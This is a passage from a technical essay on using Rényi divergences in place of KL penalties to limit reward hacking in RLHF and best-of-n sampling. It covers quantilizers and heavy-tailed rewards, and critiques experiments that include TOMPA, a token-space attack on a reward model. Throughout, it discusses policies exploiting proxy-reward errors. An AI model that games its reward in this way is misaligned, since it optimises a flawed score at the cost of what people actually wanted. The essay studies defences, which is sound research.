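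A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same order-infinity divergence as best-of-n, so by the argument at the start of this section, its proxy reward is at least as high. The next table compares the two for n = 16 with normally distributed scores, and adds a quantilizer with the same KL divergence as best-of-16. The win rate is how often the policy's response scores above a fresh draw from Q.

| Policy | KL | D_∞ | Average score (standard deviations) | Win rate |
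|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 94.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/16 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 1.97 | 96.9% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 92.0% |

The quantilizer scores higher than best-of-n at the same D_∞, but lower at the same KL divergence. Someone worried about a rare disaster of an unknown kind would prefer the quantilizer, because it scores higher than best-of-16 at the same D_∞ and both policies multiply the probability of a very rare, top-scoring event by almost exactly 16. In the running example, best-of-16 produces the exploit 1.59 percent of the time and the quantilizer 1.6 percent. The quantilizer also produces good responses 98.4 percent of the time instead of 79.9 percent, which raises the average true reward from 0.64 to 0.82.

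Best-of-n has the practical advantage of not requiring a known cutoff. A quantilizer can also be approximated without knowing the cutoff, by drawing N responses and returning one of the best k at random. The largest ratio is at most N/k, because each draw has at most a 1/k chance of being returned. Best-of-16 is the case N = 16, k = 1. Choosing at random from the best 10 of 160 has the same ratio limit and a win rate of 96.6 percent, close to that of the exact quantilizer, but it needs ten times as many draws.

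Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best continuation separately for each block of text generally achieves combinations of reward and KL divergence similar to those from choosing among complete responses, with an n ten times smaller. But the limits on the density ratio multiply across blocks, as they do across repeated decisions. Ten blocks with n = 10 allow a ratio of up to 10¹⁰ for a whole response, compared with 100 for choosing once among a hundred complete responses.

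A developer can't choose n from a known limit on the density ratio alone. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting as true reward falling beyond some value of n while the proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. In the running example, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at 0.66 at n = 22 and is below zero by n = 100. The best quantilizer, with q = 0.1, reaches a true reward of 0.89.

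Soft best-of-n chooses randomly among the n draws, favouring higher scores. Because it returns one of n draws, its largest probability ratio to the base distribution is also at most n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the KL divergence of soft best-of-n and studies how errors in the reward affect it.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n is statistically and computationally optimal, as measured by win rate, if n is well chosen. To remove the danger of choosing n too large, the paper derives an algorithm that penalises the E_M divergence, the Q-average of max(w − M, 0), which counts only the part of each density ratio w above a limit M. An infinitely strong penalty would forbid ratios above M, and the optimal policy would be the quantilizer with q = 1/M. The algorithm's performance is monotone in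 the number of draws and, unlike the chi-squared alternative described under order two, it needs no rejection sampling.

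## Rényi constraints of general order in RLHF

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, put the KL penalty and the quantilizer on a single scale. Her agent chooses a distribution P over actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_P[s] - \gamma\,D_\alpha(P\|Q),$$

where s is a score and γ is the price of one nat of divergence. At order one, the solution is the familiar exponential policy, or softmax, with w proportional to exp(s/γ). At order infinity, it is a quantilizer. Taylor's motive was that imitation and maximisation both have flaws, so an agent somewhere between them might do better than either. If Q is a model of what a human would do, P should pursue a high score in a somewhat human-like way.

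At order infinity, the optimal policy is a quantilizer, because it has the highest average score of any policy whose largest probability ratio to Q is 1/q. The best q maximises m(q) − γ ln(1/q), where m(q) is the average score in the top fraction q of Q. In the running example, ordinary, good and exploit responses score 0, 1.98 and 5.19, and the best q changes abruptly with γ. When γ is above 0.79, the agent copies Q. Between 0.69 and 0.79, it uses q = 0.1 and gives a good response 99 percent of the time. Below 0.69, it always produces the exploit. Such jumps, which also occur at order two, make γ hard to set. A hard limit on D_∞ avoids them, because loosening the limit lowers q smoothly.

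A commenter called orthonormal extended the scale to orders below one. At order zero, the agent can put nearly all its probability on the best action and spread the rest over Q while keeping the divergence at zero, so it is practically a plain maximiser. Orders between zero and one fall between maximising and softmax. In the running example, a policy that produces the exploit half the time and otherwise follows Q has a divergence of 2.76 nats at order one but only 0.63 at order one-half.

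Taylor also describes a case that causes problems at every order. A human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way the human does. Q is the AI's imitation of the human filling in a grid, so it usually gets the puzzle wrong. At order infinity, the agent also rarely solves the puzzle unless γ is very small. At a finite order, it may solve the puzzle, but only by making some ways of filling in the grid far more likely than they are under Q, and nothing ensures that these are the human's ways.

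If Q solves the puzzle only once in a billion attempts, a hard limit of 10 nats on the order-two Rényi divergence allows a success rate of at most half a percent. The same bound applied to an imitator's equally rare mistake, because the divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on whether they are good or bad.

Rényi divergences had appeared in control theory before this. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, used them as the cost of changing a system's natural dynamics, with the order setting how strongly the controller avoids risk. (Their definition has an extra factor of 1/α and puts the natural dynamics first.)

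### The best policy at each order

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a hard limit, D_α(P‖Q) ≤ B, for any order above one. In terms of the density ratio, the problem is to maximise E_Q[w·r] subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[w]=1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[w^\alpha]\le e^{(\alpha-1)B}.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier t for the first condition and μ for the second, the problem separates, and each response contributes (r − t)w − μw^α. If r is at most t, this is largest at w = 0. Otherwise, setting the derivative to zero gives r − t = αμw^(α−1). The solution is therefore

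$$w(x) \propto \big(r(x)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. The budget B determines t. For the problem to make sense, the reward needs a finite moment of order α/(α−1) under Q, which at order two means a finite variance. There is also a degenerate case. Once B reaches the logarithm of 1/Q(best responses), the best policy always produces a top-scoring response. In the running example, this happens at 6.91 nats, whatever the order.

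At order two the exponent is 1, which gives the linear chi-squared solution. As α grows, the exponent falls to zero and every response above t gets the same ratio, so the policy becomes a quantilizer. As α falls to one, the exponent k = 1/(α−1) grows and t moves towards minus infinity. Setting t = −kβ gives

$$(r+k\beta)^k = (k\beta)^k\left(1+\frac{r}{k\beta}\right)^k,$$

and the last factor tends to exp(r/β), the solution under a KL limit.

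The next table applies this to the running example. At each order, the limit is just loose enough for good responses to reach 40 percent.

| Order | Exponent 1/(α−1) | Density ratio of the exploit | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (exponential) | 100 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 10 | 47 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 15.7 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.95% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.65% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.45% |
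| ∞ | 0 | 4.0 | 0.40% |

Most of the reduction comes between orders one and two.

Truncation at t removes the responses that score *below* t, so it can't limit "the influence of extreme-reward tail events", as Zhang and colleagues say it does. From order 1.1 to order 10 in the table, t is below the lowest score and no response is removed, yet the exploit is much rarer than under KL. It is rarer because w grows more slowly. Doubling a response's lead over t multiplies its ratio by 2 at order two and by only 1.08 at order ten. Truncation still matters because it can eliminate low-scoring behaviour that people wanted to keep.

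Below order one, the same derivation gives w proportional to (t − r)^(−1/(1−α)), with t now above the highest score. The ratio w rises steeply as the score r approaches t. In the running example at order one-half, good responses never exceed 19 percent, whatever the limit. Past that peak, loosening the limit makes only the exploit more common.

### Hard limits and penalties for heavy-tailed rewards

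In the heavy-tailed mixtures that defeat a KL limit, where a share ε of draws comes from the part of Q with reward X above a threshold t, the density ratio is 1 − ε below t and 1 − ε + ε/Q(X > t) above it, so

$$\chi^2(P\|Q) = \varepsilon^2\left(\frac{1}{Q(X>t)}-1\right).$$

For the earlier example with Q(X > t) = exp(−√t), t = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 3 × 10³⁹. The table gives the divergences, in nats, of the same three mixtures as before.

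| Threshold t | ε | KL | Order 1.01 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.944 | 1.57 | 90.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.992 | 307 | 986 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 9,070 | 9,982 |

Even an order barely above one rules out the more extreme mixtures. With a hard limit of 1 nat at order two and t = 10,000, ε can't exceed about 2.5 × 10⁻²², which makes the gain in reward negligible.

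A penalty on the Rényi divergence doesn't have this effect. Consider a policy that always draws from the part of Q above the threshold. Its divergence from Q is √t at every order, because it is Q conditioned on an event, and its average reward is t + 2√t + 2. Its penalised score is then

$$t+2\sqrt t+2-\gamma\sqrt t,$$

which grows without limit as t grows, however large γ is. Taylor's objective therefore has no maximum for such a reward, even at order infinity. A chi-squared penalty does have one, because χ² for the same policy is exp(√t) − 1, which soon outgrows the reward. The logarithm in the Rényi divergence makes no difference to a hard limit but is fatal to a penalty. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' work because their theorems assume a hard limit and their experiments use a penalty.

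### The reward theorem

Zhang and colleagues state their guarantee for sub-Weibull rewards, for which the probability of a value beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K, up to a constant factor. The tails are like those of a normal distribution when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ < 1. The example above has θ = 1/2.

Let L be a scale for the reward's distance from its average under Q, large enough that E_Q[exp((|r − E_Q r|/L)^θ)] ≤ 2. For every order above one and every policy P, the theorem says

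$$\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \le L\left(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(P\|Q)+c\big]^{1/\theta}+2\right),$$

where c depends only on α and θ. The proof replaces KL with a divergence built from w·(ln(w + A))^(1/θ), which can handle heavy tails, and then bounds that by a Rényi divergence. The shift A is a constant that keeps the logarithm well behaved.

With θ = 1/2, the bound correctly grows like the square of the divergence, since drawing only from the top of Q gains D² + 2D. But its constants are very large. In that example, L is about 4.9 and the smallest c that the proof allows at order two is 9.1, so the bound is about 1,650 when P equals Q, where the true gain is zero. At a divergence of 1 nat, the bound is about 2,000, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which needs only the variance, is 5.9. The new bound becomes tighter than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound at around 16 nats.

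For heavy tails, c grows without limit as the order falls to one, which is expected because KL, the order-one case, fails for such tails. Above order two, c stays at its order-two value because the proof uses only that D_2 is at most D_α. The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose an order above two.

Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n, whose gain grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). In the example, best-of-16 raises the average reward from 2 to only 13, while a mixture with a KL divergence below one nat can raise it to 10,004.

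These theorems bound the gain in the *proxy* reward, but a policy with a small proxy gain can still lose a lot of true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability under Q, and the proxy adds an independent error with the heavy tail from the example. The best policies under an order-two limit have the following gains.

| Limit on D_2 (nats) | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in true reward |
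|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.29 |
| 1.4 | 8.0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.10 |

This improves on a KL limit, under which the proxy reward can rise without bound while the true reward barely changes. But overoptimisation returns at order two once the budget exceeds about 1.4 nats. If the responses with large errors were also harmful, the true reward could fall below its starting value.

The proof bounds changes in either direction, so it would limit a loss of true reward if r were the true reward. But applying the bound to the true reward requires knowing how heavy that reward's tail is under Q, and nobody can score enough responses accurately enough to measure this.

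### Experiments with stretched rewards

Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with Rényi penalties. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary conversations, then applied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model served as the proxy, and a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "gold" score. They fixed β at 1, tried every whole-number order from 1 to 10, trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated on 128 held-out prompts.

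The researchers made the tails heavier by replacing each proxy score r with sign(r)·|r|^κ, for κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. This keeps responses in the same order but stretches large scores. If the original score has tails like those of a normal distribution, the stretched score is sub-Weibull with θ = 2/κ, so θ = 1/4 for κ = 8.

With the stretched rewards and a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold score rose and levelled off. This is the pattern one would hope for, but I doubt it isolates the effect of the order.

 

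The main difficulty is that the same β penalizes more strongly at a higher order. For small, smooth changes to a policy, D_α is about α times the KL divergence, so β = 1 at order ten restrains the policy about as much as a KL penalty with β = 10. A more strongly restrained policy may stop before the point where the gold score collapses. Running KL with larger β would test this, but Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned each penalty separately, and in their RLHF experiment chi-squared beat KL by only 0.13.

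The plots are inconclusive. Their captions label one axis only as "divergence", and according to the appendix, the evaluation estimated Rényi divergence on 16 prompts. If each curve uses its own order, 5 nats on the order-ten curve could correspond to half a nat of KL. Plotting gold score against proxy score avoids this problem, and in that plot too the KL curve turns down while the others keep rising. But the others rise only "over the observed range", so the comparison is informative only if the Rényi runs reached the proxy scores at which the KL curve turned down.

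Stretching the reward also changes its scale. The eighth power of a standard normal score has a standard deviation of about 1,400, which makes a penalty with β = 1 about 1,400 times weaker relative to the spread of rewards. The usual form of GRPO, described in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026), divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of responses. That would cancel the change of scale, but it would also limit outliers. With the four responses sampled here, no reward can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the group's average.

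It is also unclear whether the stretched rewards had a heavy *upper* tail, which is the kind that makes a KL constraint fail. As a check, the appendix reports the average of exp(−0.4r), which is sensitive to very low rewards. For κ = 8 under KL, stretching raised this average from 1.80 to 5.77 × 10⁶. The original value and the slope reported with it almost exactly match a constant score of −1.47, so most scores in that sample must have been close to −1.5. In that region, the eighth power increases the differences between bad responses and shrinks those between better ones. A score of −1.6 becomes −43, −1.4 becomes −15, and scores between −1 and 1 stay in that range.

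A second set of experiments added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the proxy. The gold score again rose and levelled off, but these runs used only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so there is no KL run to compare them with. The noise also averages to zero for every response, so a policy can't raise its expected reward by exploiting it, and the runs therefore test whether training tolerates noisy rewards rather than whether the penalty prevents reward hacking.

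The gold score comes from another reward model, which is larger than the proxy and agrees better with human judgements. But both models come from the Qwen family, so they may share some errors.

### A token-space attack

Zhang and colleagues' other experiment used TOMPA, another group's 2026 attack that searches for token sequences a reward model scores highly, even if they make no sense as text. The attacking policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1. Training used the unstretched reward, 5,000 prompts with eight responses to each, and β = 1.

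A language model represents each token by a number, and Qwen and Llama number their tokens differently. The attack omits the prompt and passes Qwen's numbers straight to the Llama-based model, which processes them as different tokens. The researchers computed the gold score by decoding the same numbers with Llama's vocabulary and scoring the resulting text with a third reward model.

Under KL, the target's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off. The target's scores also had a lighter upper tail than under KL, especially at order 4. This is better evidence about upper tails than the stretched rewards provide, because the extreme scores came from real flaws in a reward model.

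This result provides little evidence about the quality of answers, though. A sensible answer from Qwen generally turns into nonsense when decoded with Llama's vocabulary, so the gold model was scoring scrambled text from the start, and without access to the question. Staying close to Q therefore has no clear connection to answer quality in this experiment. The comparison also uses the same β at every order, so a stronger overall restraint could again explain part of the difference.

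### f-DPO and related methods

Several other methods replace KL with a family of divergences, but most of them use orders below one or measure something other than departure from a reference. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, generalise DPO to f-divergences. For an f-divergence penalty, the formula that recovers the reward from the policy is

$$r = \beta f'(w) + \text{constant}.$$

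The theorem holds if f′ is invertible and undefined at w = 0, because the optimal policy then gives every response nonzero probability. This condition excludes all orders above one, the same orders that help with heavy tails. For chi-squared, for example, f′(w) = 2(w − 1), which is finite at zero. χPO avoids this problem by adding a KL term.

Wang and colleagues use an α that runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to a Rényi order of 1 − α. They tested the method, f-DPO, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

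| Divergence | Rényi order | Accuracy (%) | Entropy of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of P from Q | 1 | 67.2 | 12.25 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.7 | 59.8 | 12.85 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 61.7 | 12.90 |
| α = 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 12.98 |
| KL of Q from P | (limit at 0) | 54.3 | 13.01 |

Lower orders gave more varied responses and generally lower accuracy. This tradeoff is sensible if the concern is that RLHF makes a model repetitive, but it does not help with rare exploits, which lower orders restrain less. Wang and colleagues also tried other divergences in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Adding the penalty to the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than KL does. Treating the penalty as a separate term in the loss worked better.

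The choice of divergence also affects which responses a model explores. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under α-divergences in the same range, existing exploration bonuses favour responses that the reference model already produces often. Under KL, these bonuses have no effect on the policy. The two sampling strategies in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* are designed to collect comparisons efficiently under a given penalty, not to identify which penalty best prevents reward hacking.

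*APO* (Wang, 2025) uses an α-divergence to pull the policy towards a target distribution that favours high-reward responses. Wang notes that this divergence is distinct from Rényi's. Training starts with values of α that encourage the policy to cover all the good responses, and moves towards values that concentrate it on the best ones only while the policy is both confident and improving. The method anchors each update to the policy from the previous step, so nothing limits the total distance from the original model. On mathematics problems, it performed about as well as GRPO and a variant of GRPO.

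Haldar and colleagues propose f-GRPO, which separates responses with above-average reward from those with below-average reward and trains the policy to increase an estimate of the divergence between the two groups. They prove that, for suitable choices of the training function, the average reward rises at every step until the policy produces only responses with the highest possible reward. This is desirable when the reward is a reliable check of a mathematical answer, but with a flawed reward model, the policy would always produce responses that exploit its flaws. For that setting, they add a second loss based directly on human preferences.

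## How the choice of order affects the bounds

A developer can use Rényi divergences after training, to work out what a finished policy P might do, or before training, to limit what P can become. An order that works well for one purpose can work badly for the other. After training, every order gives a valid bound, so the developer can keep the tightest. Before training, the developer has to pick an order without knowing P, and the choice changes which policies the optimiser can reach.

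### The tightest bound for a known shift

Let Q be the standard normal distribution and let P be the same distribution shifted by μ, so that D_α is αμ²/2. Let E be a rare event and write L for ln(1/Q(E)). Hölder's event bound becomes

$$\ln P(E) \le \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\alpha\mu^2}{2}-L\right) = \frac{(\alpha-1)\mu^2}{2} - L + \frac{L}{\alpha}.$$

Raising the order increases the first term and shrinks the last one. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ²/2 = L/α², so the best order and the bound it gives are

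$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\mu}, \qquad P(E) \le \exp\left(-\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{2L}-\mu\big)^2\right),$$

provided μ is less than √(2L). The next table takes μ = 1 and an event with a probability of one in a million under Q. (The first row uses the yes/no inequality for KL.)

| Order | Divergence (nats) | Bound on P(E) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.00027 |
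| 5.26 (best) | 2.63 | 0.00012 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.00036 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.027 |
| ∞ | ∞ | none |

Among one-in-a-million events, the upper tail x > 4.75 has the highest probability under P, 0.000087. The best bound is about a third higher than this, while the order-two bound is 19 times as high. Above order 27.6, the bound exceeds 1.

The choice of order affects the bound because each order gives most weight to a different part of the distribution. Multiplying the density of Q by w^α gives a multiple of a normal density centred at αμ. D_2 therefore mostly reflects density ratios near x = 2, while D_20 reflects ratios near x = 20, where neither distribution produces samples in practice. The best order puts the centre at 5.26, just inside the event.

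The best order therefore depends on the event and the shift. For μ = 1, it is 3.7 for a one-in-a-thousand event and 6.4 for a one-in-a-billion event. Halving the shift doubles the best order. The bound changes slowly near the best order, and in the example any order from 4 to 8 gives a bound within a factor of 1.6 of the best.

For common events, an order below one can give the tightest bound. For example, the event x > 0 has probability 0.5 under Q and 0.84 under P. The KL divergence limits its probability under P to at most 0.95, and the divergence of order one-half limits it to at most 0.915.

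Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, prove that choosing the best order separately for each event gives the tightest bounds obtainable from upper limits on D_α alone. Their worst cases have only two outcomes. Here, a policy that gives E a probability of 0.00012 and scales down all other probabilities to compensate satisfies every limit D_α ≤ α/2, so those limits cannot rule it out. Knowing the exact value of D_α at every order would give all the moments of w, which in this example would be enough to recover E's true probability, 0.000087.

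### The same calculation in differential privacy

Privacy researchers have studied this optimisation more closely than alignment researchers have. Differential privacy concerns randomised procedures that publish statistics about a dataset. Let P and Q be the distributions of the published output with and without one person's record. The strictest definition requires D_∞ ≤ ε in both directions, so that no output becomes more than e^ε times as likely because of that person. A procedure that adds normally distributed noise can never satisfy this, since its D_∞ is infinite. The usual relaxation is

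$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon}Q(E) + \delta \quad\text{for every event } E,$$

which people often describe, a little loosely, as a limit on the largest ratio that may fail with probability δ.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, shows that a limit on D_α gives this guarantee with

$$\varepsilon = D_\alpha + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

The proof splits Hölder's event bound into two cases. If e^(D_α)·Q(E) is at most δ^(α/(α−1)), the bound gives P(E) ≤ δ. Otherwise it gives P(E) ≤ e^(D_α)·Q(E)·δ^(−1/(α−1)), which equals e^ε·Q(E).

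The analyst then minimises ε over α, a step that *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) gives explicitly. For the normal shift with μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the best order is 6.26, which gives a ratio e^ε of 316, compared with the exact ratio of about 133. Order 2 would give 2.7 million, and order 20 would give about 46,000.

Much of that gap comes from the conversion. A sharper formula by Canonne and colleagues reduces the ratio to about 185, and is one of two that *Objective Perturbation* uses in its experiments. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) had already improved Mironov's conversion by determining which pairs of probabilities a limit on D_α permits, and *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) derives the best possible conversion from a single order. Mironov's version is still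 used because it is easy to read. *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking* (2026), for example, uses Mironov's formula in its theorem and the sharper formula in its simulations.

The additive δ is awkward for safety purposes because the converted guarantee allows an event a probability of δ under P, however rare the event is under Q. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee limits a one-in-a-billion event to about 1.3 in a million, while the direct Rényi bound gives 0.38 in a million. Mironov makes the same comparison and finds the Rényi analysis stronger, especially for events rarer than δ. The Rényi bound requires an estimate of Q(E), however, because the factor by which an event's probability can rise depends on how rare the event is under Q. A procedure with D_10 ≤ 0.1 can raise a one-in-two chance by a factor of at most 1.17, a one-in-a-thousand chance by 2.18 and a one-in-a-million chance by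 4.36.

Computing the divergence at a few orders can be enough to get close to the best bound. For a mixture of procedures repeated up to 100 times, Mironov compared the bounds from the best order overall with those from the best of thirteen orders (twelve from 1.5 to 64, and infinity), and the two curves were nearly identical. In the normal example, order 5 is the closest of the thirteen to the optimal order, and it gives a bound less than 1 percent above the optimum.

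Mironov also uses the optimisation for repeated steps. Suppose each of n steps changes the probability of any action by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction, whatever happened before. The limits on D_∞ add up to nε. Mironov proves that D_α is at most 2αnε², and notes that Bun and Steinke improved the 2 to 1/2. With 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the improved limit is D_α ≤ α/2, the same curve as for the normal shift above. The D_∞ limit of 10 allows a one-in-a-million event to become 22,000 times more likely, while the best finite order allows a factor of only 116.

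This is encouraging for agents that take many actions, but the condition is strict. A quantilizer does not satisfy it, because it reduces the probability of low-scoring actions to zero, which is a change by an infinite factor.

### One budget, three orders

When the divergence is used as a constraint, its order affects which distributions P are allowed. Suppose the proxy reward is standard normal under Q and a developer imposes a hard limit of 2 nats on the divergence. The table shows the largest average gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations, followed by three probabilities for an event that Q produces once in a million responses.

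| Order of the limit | Largest gain | Worst case | Optimiser, top millionth of scores | Optimiser, exploit scored at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.0029 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 0.0025 | 0.00003 | 0.00014 |
| ∞ | 1.61 | 0.0000074 | 0.0000074 | 0.0000074 |

The gains come from the optimal policies derived in earlier sections: exponential weights at order one, linear weights above a cutoff at order two, and a quantilizer at order infinity. Going from order one to order infinity reduces the gain by 20 percent and the worst case by a factor of about 24,000.

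The worst case is the highest probability that any policy within the limit can assign to the event. At order two, Hölder's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0027. The exact value is 0.0025, which can be solved for directly because the worst case involves only two outcomes, the event happening or not happening.

The worst-case column can seem to overstate the risk, because an optimiser usually picks a much milder policy. If the event is the top millionth of the normal scores, the best policy under the KL limit is a normal distribution shifted by 2. That policy produces the event 0.29 percent of the time, about 60 times less often than the limit allows. If the event is unrelated to the reward, none of these policies makes it more likely.

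But the optimiser moves towards the worst case when the reward model makes a large mistake about a rare response. In the last column, the reward model scores the one-in-a-million response 20 standard deviations above average. Under the KL limit, the best policy uses that response 17 percent of the time, close to the 18 percent that the limit permits. Under the order-two limit, it uses it about once in 7,000 responses. The size of the error doesn't affect the quantilizer, because it already gave the top-scoring responses their maximum ratio.

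The choice of column depends on how much one trusts the reward model where it has almost no data. A developer confident that errors stay within a few standard deviations can reasonably use the milder column, but a safety guarantee meant to hold for any reward has to use the worst case.

### Equal reward instead of an equal budget

A 2-nat limit is stricter at a higher order, so comparing orders at the same number of nats favours high orders on safety and low orders on reward. It is fairer to fix the gain in proxy reward and compare how much harm each limit still allows.

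A gain of 2.00 standard deviations requires a Rényi divergence limit of 2.00 nats at order one, 2.60 at order two and 2.85 at order infinity.

| Probability under Q | KL ≤ 2.00 | D_2 ≤ 2.60 | D_∞ ≤ 2.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.18 | 0.0035 | 0.000017 |

High orders keep almost all of their advantage for very rare events, here with no loss of proxy reward. For an event with a probability of about one in twenty, the order hardly matters. For more common events, KL gives a slightly better guarantee, though a bound of 0.95 is weak.

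A high order has the drawback of ruling out many responses entirely. The KL-optimal policy gives every response some probability, but the order-two policy drops the lowest-scoring 87 percent of responses and the quantilizer drops the lowest 94 percent. If the proxy undervalues something in the discarded part, such as variety or a cautious refusal, these policies lose it completely.

### Polynomial tails

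With a heavy enough tail, even a chi-squared limit fails to control the average. Let X be a reward or a loss with a Pareto tail of index a, so that Q(X > x) = x^(−a) for x ≥ 1. The average of X under Q is a/(a−1), and is finite only if a is above 1. Hölder's inequality bounds the average under P using the moment of X of order α/(α−1), the same moment that the optimal policy of Zhang and colleagues requires. For a Pareto tail this moment is finite only if α/(α−1) is less than a, which means

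$$\alpha > \frac{a}{a-1}.$$

At a = 3 the order must exceed 1.5, at a = 2 it must exceed 2, and at a = 1.5 it must exceed 3. At a = 1.1 it must exceed 11.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Consider again a policy that follows Q with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws from the part of Q where X exceeds t. For large t, its E_Q[w^α] is approximately 1 + ε^α·t^(a(α−1)). Keeping this constant as t grows requires ε to shrink like t^(−a(α−1)/α), and the gain in the average then grows like

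$$t^{\,1-a(\alpha-1)/\alpha},$$

which goes to infinity when α is less than a/(a−1). With a = 1.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, thresholds of 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹² give gains of 30, 300 and 3,000. That is slow compared with the explosion under KL, but the gain has no upper limit.

At exactly order 3, these mixtures no longer produce an unlimited gain, but other policies do. If w grows like √X/ln X in the tail, the Q-average of w³ is finite and the average of X under P is infinite. Mixing a small enough share of such a policy into Q makes D_3 arbitrarily small, while the average of X under the mixture stays infinite.

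An order barely above the threshold also gives a loose bound. With a = 1.5 and a limit of 1 nat, the average of X is 3 under Q, and Hölder's inequality bounds its average under P by 33 at order 3.1, 11 at order 4 and 8.2 at order infinity.

The rewards in Zhang and colleagues' theorem have tails that shrink faster than any power, so the bounds hold for them at every order above one. Other quantities, such as a trading agent's profits and losses, may have polynomial tails. For these, order two, though convenient in almost all other cases, requires the loss to have finite variance under Q, which a finite sample can't establish.

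### Arguments for high and low orders

Training in several stages gives another reason to prefer high orders. Developers often use the model from one stage as the reference for the next, so each stage limits only the change from the previous model. The KL divergence of the final model from the original can exceed the sum of the KL divergences of the stages. In an earlier example, the probability of an exploit rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If a second stage then raises it to one in ten, the KL divergence for that stage is 0.37, but the KL divergence of the final model from the original is 1.75.

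At order infinity, the limits do add up, to 18.4 nats in this case. Orders in between obey a weaker rule. Mironov proves that

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q) \le D_\alpha(P\|R) + D_\infty(R\|Q),$$

and, as one of several alternatives, that D_2(P‖Q) is at most 1.5·D_4(P‖R) + D_3(R‖Q). A developer who wants to guarantee an order-two limit relative to the original model therefore has to track higher orders at each stage.

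The main argument against a very high order is that it forbids harmless changes. A limit on D_∞ rules out shifting a normal distribution by even a hundredth of a standard deviation, yet it permits a quantilizer that discards most of Q's probability mass. High-order divergences are also harder to estimate from samples because they depend on the rarest responses.

Low orders are better suited to harms that are common and mild. In the equal-reward table, a high order has no benefit for an event that Q produces one time in twenty, and most complaints about a chatbot's tone or verbosity concern behaviour at least that common. Orders below one are weaker constraints than KL, so they are useful mainly for bounding a policy that is already trained.

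One could also limit a whole range of orders, as zero-concentrated differential privacy does by requiring D_α ≤ γα for every order from one upwards. With γ = 2 in the normal example, the limit at order one is 2 nats, which caps the gain in proxy reward at 2.00. The KL-optimal policy still achieves this gain because it meets every other limit with equality. The worst case for a one-in-a-million event, however, falls from 0.18 under the KL limit alone to 0.005. An order-two limit that allows the same gain lowers it slightly further, to 0.0035, but forces the policy to stop producing the lower-scoring responses. The alignment proposals described so far each limit a single order, and limiting a range seems worth borrowing from differential privacy.

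### Choosing the order from data

There is no established method for choosing α for an alignment constraint. Zhang and colleagues compared orders 1 to 10 without a rule for choosing among them, and left adaptive estimation of the order to future work. They point to Ferrari and Yang, who in 2010 chose the order of a related statistical estimator by minimising its estimated mean squared error. That criterion favours accuracy on average, which may not suit a safety limit.

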